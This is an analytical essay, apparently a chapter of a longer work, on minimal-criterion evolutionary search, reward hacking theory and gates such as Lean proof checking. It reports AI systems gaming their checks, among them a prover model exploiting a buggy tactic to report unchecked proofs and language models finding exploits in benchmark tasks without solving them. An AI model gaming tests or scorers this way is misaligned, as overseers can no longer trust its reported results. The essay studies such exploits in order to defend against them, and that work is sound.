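Soros and Stanley built an artificial world called Chromaria to test their ideas. It starts as a white area with a coloured border. Each creature is a coloured shape steered by a neural network, and both its body and its network evolve. A creature has 200 time steps to find ground that matches its colours, and one attempt to plant itself there. If it succeeds, its body stays there permanently and it joins a queue of up to 100 parents that take turns to reproduce. Creatures get no reward for matching especially well or for being different.

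The population partly sets its own criterion, because planted bodies change the colour of the ground. Soros and Stanley tested the effect of this by preventing creatures from sensing one another in 10 of 20 runs. The population spread beyond its original planting areas in none of those runs but in all of the other 10, where the variance in the creatures' positions was about 2.5 times as high in one version of the world and 3.4 times as high in another.

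The program sorts the pixels of the body and the ground into eight colours. It works out each colour's share of the pixels in the body and in the ground, then adds up the differences. An all-red body on all-blue ground differs by 1 for red and 1 for blue, so the total is 2, the highest possible.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied how close the match had to be. They ran Chromaria 50 times from the same starting creature, for 350,000 reproductions each time. In ten of the runs they removed the criterion, so every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. To measure variety, they divided the possible mixtures of red, green and blue into 216 groups and counted how many the creatures occupied during a run. They also counted how many separate clusters the occupied groups formed at any one time.

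| Required match | Runs | Colour groups occupied during a run | Clusters at one time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 | Steady change in bodies and behaviour |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 | The widest range of behaviour |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.2 | Creatures stopped planting altogether |

The criterion was less strict than the percentages suggest. The 2014 paper measures the total difference out of 8, although it can never exceed 2, so a difference of 1 counts as only 12.5%. At 87.5%, a creature could pass with almost half its pixels in colours that the ground didn't contain. If the 2016 study used the same scale, the 75% criterion passed any creature that shared any colour with the ground. In that case, a creature mainly had to wait for the permitted time and try to plant.

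The share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled under all three criteria. Without a criterion, it fell to zero, and many creatures crashed into walls. This is good evidence that a weak criterion can preserve an ability that random mutation would otherwise destroy.

The rising success rate also counts against a strong reading of step 1 of the relocation claim, that nothing maintains quality once candidates pass. A parent whose offspring usually plant successfully will have more descendants than one whose offspring usually fail. A yes-or-no gate therefore rewards passing reliably, though it doesn't reward doing better than the gate requires or having qualities it doesn't test.

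Even in Chromaria, the designers had to add rules of their own to keep out trivial behaviour. The easiest way to exploit the criterion would be to plant immediately. In the 2016 version, each creature starts on top of its parent, which is likely to have similar colours, so Soros and colleagues disallowed planting during the first 25 time steps. The 2014 version started every creature at the centre of the world and eliminated any that tried to plant too close to it.

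The 25-step rule only requires a delay, so a creature could turn on the spot until the ban ended, using its built-in compass as a timer, and then plant on its parent. Soros and colleagues observed something similar under the 87.5% criterion, where some creatures ignored the colours, moved in a smooth arc and planted at a certain heading. These creatures were false passes only if the aim was for them to look for matching ground rather than just end up on it. Under the strict criterion, creatures did respond to colour. Some turned left at an edge between magenta and blue, then planted when they reached a white patch. The ground had fewer colours in those runs, which made it easier to read.

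### Mazes and solvers that qualify each other

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved two populations together, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer robots through them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. The method needs no behaviour description or archive, yet a single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes, and the mazes became more complex.

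A maze that a robot has solved must be solvable, so the criterion can't be wrong about solvability. But a nearly empty maze also qualifies, as does every network that can drive straight to its exit, so the rules would allow both populations to stay at that level forever.

The increase in complexity shows that this did not happen, though the criterion did not reward complexity. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, explain that complexity can arise in this system only through drift. Drift is probably enough to start the increase, because mazes that begin simple have little room to become simpler and many ways to become more complex. But the method does not select for better solutions, so a network that takes a long route does as well as one that takes the shortest. It also discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn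 to solve it with a little training.

The original rules also let every network qualify through the same easy maze. *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation* (Brant and Stanley, 2020) addressed this by limiting how many times each maze could be used to qualify. For example, if at most 5 networks can qualify through each maze, 250 networks need at least 50 mazes. As intended, this kept the populations varied without comparing their members' genes. The limit alone does not require the mazes to be very different, so near-copies of an easy maze would still satisfy it.

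Earlier research on coevolution found that when two populations compete, one may also get so far ahead that every member of the other loses every contest. The losers then all have the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, call this disengagement and propose a method of counteracting it. *Caring versus Sharing* studies a different remedy, which reduces the advantage competitors gain from beating all their opponents. In a simple matching game, this worked differently from making competitors share resources, and it could also make the populations less likely to get stuck at a mediocre level.

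Minimal criterion coevolution prevents one form of disengagement, because mazes that no network can solve don't survive, but it doesn't prevent the opposite form, in which every network can solve every maze.

### Neither too hard nor too easy

POET adds an upper limit to exclude challenges that are too easy. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers, which score mainly for moving forward and lose 100 points if they fall. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) points out that POET has two minimal criteria, one for parents and one for the difficulty of new courses. In the 2019 experiments, the system worked as follows:

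1. A course could produce altered copies once its walker scored at least 200, which usually meant that the walker could reach the end.
2. Each copy inherited its parent's walker. POET considered the new course only if this walker scored between 50 and 300 on it.
3. Each walker trained on its own course.
4. At intervals, POET tried walkers on one another's courses and replaced a resident walker if a visitor did better.

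A course counted as solved when its walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. A new course could qualify even if its inherited walker already solved it, so the upper limit was loose.

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best score on any of them was 39.6. These walkers had learned to go forward a little and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's lower limit of 50 would exclude walkers that froze this early. A walker that got somewhat further before freezing could pass, but the damage would be limited because its course could not produce copies until a walker scored 200.

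A less obvious fault survived for a time. On flat ground, one walker learned to move along without fully standing up. This gait eventually scored 309, far above the score POET required, and further training on the same course did not change it. Meanwhile, POET had added small stumps to a copy of the course, and the walker there learned to stand and jump over them. POET moved that walker back to the flat course, where its descendant reached 349. Competition between walkers had corrected a fault that passed both criteria. When Wang and colleagues turned off these transfers in three further runs, POET solved none of the most difficult courses.

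Transfers could also succeed by luck. Visitors replaced residents in about half of all attempts, and Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) later concluded in *Enhanced POET* that the original test was prone to false positives because scores varied by chance. In the new version, a visitor must beat the highest of the resident's last five scores twice, first without further training and then after one training step.

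Enhanced POET also measures novelty differently. The original described courses by a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, so it would eventually run out of new kinds of course. The enhanced version builds more varied terrain and compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. A course counts as novel if the walkers rank in an unusual order. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course with high stumps.

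Describing each course by how the walkers rank on it lets the population determine the behaviour description as well as the criterion. Nobody has to choose features by hand, but the ranking is another measurement that can go wrong. If several walkers are almost equally good, small random differences in their scores can change their order and make an ordinary course look new.

### A sound gate with a faulty reward

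*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (Dharna, Togelius and Soros, 2020) adapted POET to simple video games. Its system, PINSKY, admits a new level only if a planning program beats it and a player that moves at random doesn't. These two players do not evolve, so this test does not depend on the current population.

The reward for the evolving players was less reliable. In one game, a player wins by taking a key to a door, but it also earns points for killing monsters, and these points can exceed the reward for winning. One player picked up the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever. The players solved 64% of the admitted levels with one door and 12.7% of those with several.

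The researchers then removed the points for killing monsters. The new reward was higher for reaching the goal quickly, zero for surviving without reaching the goal, and negative for dying. In two new runs with single-door levels, players solved 90% and 83% of the levels. The original failure had little to do with the gate, and changing the reward removed most of it. The comparison involves very few runs, but the improvement is large and the sword-swinging suggests a clear cause.

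More recent work on artificial life has tried doing without a minimum score. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) ranked simulated creatures against one another on several objectives at once, and found that this produced a diverse population. But if the whole population deteriorated, the highest-ranked creatures would still reproduce, whereas in Chromaria a creature that cannot plant has no offspring, however badly the others do.

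## Whether any criterion of viability can avoid being exploited

Letting the population set its own criterion did not free the designers of Chromaria or POET from writing rules, and some of those rules let trivial or faulty behaviour through. A regress argument suggests that every gate will have this problem:

1. Every gate is a measure.
2. Every measure has errors.
3. A search can select for any error.
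4. A repaired gate is still a gate, so the same steps apply to it.

The first premise is safe, unless the designer defines the aim as whatever the gate tests, as with reproduction.

The second has some formal support. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts an economic model of incentives to prove that, under five assumptions, an optimised AI agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. But that effort may still be enough for competence, which is all a gate has to test.

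The third premise is the weakest. A search can exploit an error only if it can reach a candidate that triggers the error and if the error is large enough to lift a bad candidate over the pass mark. Suppose a designer wants a true quality of at least τ and knows that the score exceeds true quality by at most e. A gate at τ + e then admits no candidate whose true quality is below τ, however long the search runs and however strongly it rewards novelty, though it also rejects some good candidates. So the regress stops wherever the error has a known limit that is small compared with the range of scores. Many of the gates and scores in the earlier cases had no such limit. Feldt's simulator, for example, could record the most violent braking as the gentlest.

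### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns each policy π a value J(π), the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

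J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a reversal.

Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning that for some policies in the set, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Two reward functions that are unhackable over such a set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. So if a proxy and the true reward each distinguish between some policies but don't rank them all identically, they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

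In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy never reverses the true ranking of the eight fixed plans, each of which specifies which rooms to clean. If the robot may also act at random, the proxy reverses the ranking in some cases. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both measures. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true value of 1.5 but a proxy value of 0.5.

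For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, and these points must not all lie on one line. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, the designer's own proxy may be hackable.

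Skalse and colleagues prove that looking only at high-scoring policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy score still contains an open set. The score is therefore not a reliable way to rank candidates, even among those that clear a high pass mark.

### Does the theorem cover a yes-or-no gate?

The theorem covers only some gates, because it is about expected rewards, and a gate that compares a policy's overall value with a pass mark is not an expected reward. For example, a gate that passes every policy whose true value is at least 10 and fails the rest ignores most differences in quality, but it never reverses the true ranking, because every policy that passes is at least as good as every policy that fails. In general, a gate avoids reversals exactly when no failing candidate is better than a passing one. A pass mark in the wrong place can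 still meet this condition, but an exploit that lets a very bad candidate through usually violates it.

The theorem applies when a search rewards the rate of passing over many random trials. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a step-shaped proxy for a bell-shaped true reward. Similarly, suppose the pass mark is 50, one robot always scores 50, and another scores 100 in half its trials and 40 in the rest. The second robot averages 70, but a search that rewards the pass rate ranks the first higher because it passes every trial.

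Novelty also reorders the candidates above the gate, and will sometimes rank a worse one above a better one. By the strict definition, then, almost every gated search is hackable. This matters little to a designer who wants many different candidates that are all good enough. That designer needs to know how many bad candidates pass the gate, a number the theorem doesn't provide.

The definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however hard the pair is to find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, in which a proxy is hackable if the best policy for it does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*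 (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. A repair can therefore guarantee that the best policy for the proxy does at least as well as the base policy, even if the proxy is still imperfect.

### How much error a search can reach

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the main theorem to simulators. If a simulator is wrong in a way that affects the ranking of policies at all, it reverses some pair in any set that contains an open set. But the paper also limits how large the reversals can be. Let δ be the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones, and let H be roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its formula can be rearranged to give

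ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

No two policies can be ranked in opposite orders with both differences larger than ε. Since ε also limits how far the simulator can overstate any one policy, a designer could use it as the safety margin e. If δ is 1% and H is 10, the margin is 0.83 out of a possible 10. If H is 100 instead, the margin is about 50 out of 100, and the gate would reject many good candidates. A fault like the one that threw Sims's jumping creatures into the air makes δ close to 1, so the margin covers almost the whole scale.

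*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* bounds the damage by how far a search moves from its starting distribution. When a search draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the average overstatement can rise by at most

M × √(d/2), where d ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

and M is the width of the range of possible errors. For 4 candidates the limit is 0.56M. By 20 candidates it exceeds M, so it says nothing, and evolutionary searches often test hundreds of thousands.

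Where the errors lie matters more than distance. The paper gives an example with five possible outputs, which occur 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5% of the time and have true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Score A overrates the two rarest outputs. Score B gives its highest mark to the commonest one, which is worthless. Adding a gate at 0.8 to the paper's figures gives these average true values:

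| How the search chooses | Score A (rare exploits) | Score B (common exploit) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no gate | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| At random from outputs that pass | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Evenly across outputs that pass | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Always the highest score | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A search for novelty tends to spread evenly across the outputs that pass. This is much worse than random choice when exploits are rare, but it doubles the average true value when the exploit is common, because it stops the exploit from crowding out the one good output that passes.

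### Weaker pressure, or a reward for extra quality

Limiting the pressure for novelty should therefore help against rare exploits. If no passing candidate is more than k times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, the quantilizer bound on bad outcomes rises only k-fold. In the worked model, exploits made up at most 1% of the selection when candidates above the gate were chosen at random, so a mild preference for novelty with k = 5 would make them at most 5%. As before, the bound is reliable only for a single round of selection.

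The formal evidence for weaker selection pressure mostly concerns scores, not novelty. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a softened choice in which the highest-scoring response does not always win. If the errors in the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σᵣ, always taking the highest score makes the average error of the chosen response grow without limit as the number of candidates rises. Under the softened choice, the average error approaches σᵣ²/σ, where σ sets how soft the choice is. It is hard to know when to stop adding candidates, because the score can keep rising while the true value falls. With score A, keeping the best of eight outputs gives a true value of 0.68, but keeping the best of 100 gives 0.29, which is worse than no selection.

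A designer can also keep some reward for quality above the threshold. Like maximising the score, this helps against exploits that barely pass but backfires if exploits score highest, as they do under score A. The evidence from language models is mixed. DARLING, which always rewards higher quality, raised judged quality but hardly changed variety. The theorem about high-scoring policies is another reason for caution, because the score can still misrank candidates above the threshold.

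### Machine-checked proof as a gate

Mathematics has a gate that comes very close to the goal. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose Lean proofs for a benchmark of unsolved problems over programs that check a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and even where such checks are possible, they produce both false positives and false negatives.

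The kernel has had errors, and people have exploited them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had skipped a check on part of certain definitions. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the proof. Six days before that release, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

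A bug of this kind is the worst sort of exploit for a search that rewards variety. It lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows, so one such exploit would open every cell in the earlier cell model.

Some false proofs avoid the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short one that depends on an error in Lean's compiled code. It works only with an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well as the kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind a proof shows when that option was used.

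These people were looking for bugs, but training can also find them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three false proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The proofs used a search command with a since-fixed bug that let it report success without a properly checked proof. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught the smaller version of the model to exploit this command, which might explain why it beat the larger version on some problems.

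A wrong statement is a more common problem than a faulty kernel. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors have corrected 291 errors. One definition required all the coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zero coefficients above its highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would be trivially true.

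An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements risk a false pass. Yet when automated provers run across the whole collection, inspecting their results mainly reveals wrong statements. Selection would produce this pattern even without a reward for novelty. For example, if 30 of 1,000 open problems are easy by mistake, and the provers solve all of those plus 5 of the others, then 30 of their 35 successes are false passes.

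The original problem can be wrong or vague too. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the statement. His fellow mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, later explained that Erdős had left out a key condition, so the problem followed from a known result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar doubt about a January 2026 proof, which arose because the published problem was too vague to show which version Erdős had meant.

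OpenAI avoided part of this danger when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Its Lean proof used a statement that *Formal Conjectures* already contained, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. But people may want more than a correct proof. A study led by Anders Hansen, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, found that the Lean proof differs from the one in OpenAI's accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but the kernel's acceptance of that code doesn't show that the paper is correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said that the 166-page paper had taught them very little. Tao argued in a lecture, reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems,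 researchers ask*, that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. If the aim is understanding, an unreadable proof passes the check without achieving that aim, even if every step is right.

### Fresh tests, several gates and human inspection

Fresh tests work because a search cannot have selected for errors on inputs that were not used in it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined program repairs that a project had kept as training data because they passed its tests. Of the 873 that differed from the reference repair, 530 behaved differently from it on at least one new input. Some of those differences may be harmless, like the different spacing printed by the sorting programs. But 169 repairs differed on an input that the task description covered, and those differences are more likely to be faults.

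Keeping a test's code secret is weaker protection. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) told three language models to pass 1,968 computer tasks without solving them. The models couldn't see the checking code but still found exploits in 323 tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, describe benchmarks that draw new questions from recent sources, which makes memorised answers less useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that new questions don't help if the same faulty judge marks the answers. A hidden test also loses its independence if its results repeatedly influence which candidates survive.

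Using several gates helps if their errors are independent. Two such gates that each pass 1% of bad candidates would both pass only 1 in 10,000, but a search can look for that one. Kumar's Collatz proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. The latest version would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design. Adding checkers is therefore much less useful if they share code, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) promises investment in more independent checkers.

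People can concentrate on inspecting the most novel candidates that pass, since these are the most likely to fall where nobody has tested the viability criterion. Mouret and colleagues did something similar when they chose the most unusual gaits for trials on the real robot. In *Formal Conjectures*, a person checks the statement of an open problem whenever a proof of it appears, and these checks have exposed errors that earlier review missed. But inspecting only the most novel candidates would miss an exploit that fills many cells with ordinary-looking behaviour. Inspecting a random sample as well can catch this kind of exploit. If 100 randomly chosen candidates contain no false passes, the true share of false passes is probably below about 3%. Both methods depend on people recognising false passes.

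### Whether patching converges

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* found that many tasks had several unrelated exploits, so patching one often leaves others open. Its method therefore alternates attacks and repairs, which forces the attacker to find a new exploit each time. A repair for one task often applies to others, which speeds up the process.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) tested whether repeated patching eventually leaves few exploits to find. Its tool, BenchJack, searches a benchmark for exploits, patches them and attacks again. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. On four carefully designed benchmarks, the success rate of new attacks then fell in each of three further rounds. But where the AI agent ran in the same process as the program that scored it, attackers easily got round the patches. Separating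 the agent from the scoring program removes a whole class of exploits. Patching individual exploits doesn't, because the agent still has access to its own score.

This is good evidence against the claim that every repair only moves the error. It is weaker evidence that the exploits ever run out, because a falling success rate may only mean that the attacker has run out of ideas. Lean's kernel had been in use for years before the bugs of July 2026 were found. One of its developers suggested that they were found then because AI models had become strong enough to find them. A gate that is safe against current searches may therefore be exploited by stronger ones.

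### Moving an error to where people can check it

The strongest reply to the regress is that moving an error can still help if its new place is easier to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Lean moves the risk of error from those lines to a short statement, which experts can read, and a small kernel, whose result independent checkers can test.

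Designers can also choose problems whose formal statements are especially easy to check. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need only elementary operations, so the risk of a wrong formal statement is relatively low. For its benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI had an expert review every statement that software had translated into Lean.

Other repairs vary in how much they gain from moving the error:

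| Repair | Where the remaining error lies | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement and the kernel | Read the statement, and run independent checkers |
| Predicting where a robot simulator is wrong | The prediction | Try some of the gaits on the real robot |
| Penalising answers in the wrong language | The program that detects the language | Test it on texts whose language is known |
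| Replacing an exact answer check with a reward model | The reward model's judgement of each response | Read a large sample of responses |

The effort of checking matters most when a search produces widely varied candidates. Experts have to check a formal statement only once, however many different proofs of it the search finds. But a reward model can be wrong about each new response in a different way, so earlier checks become less informative as the responses become more varied.
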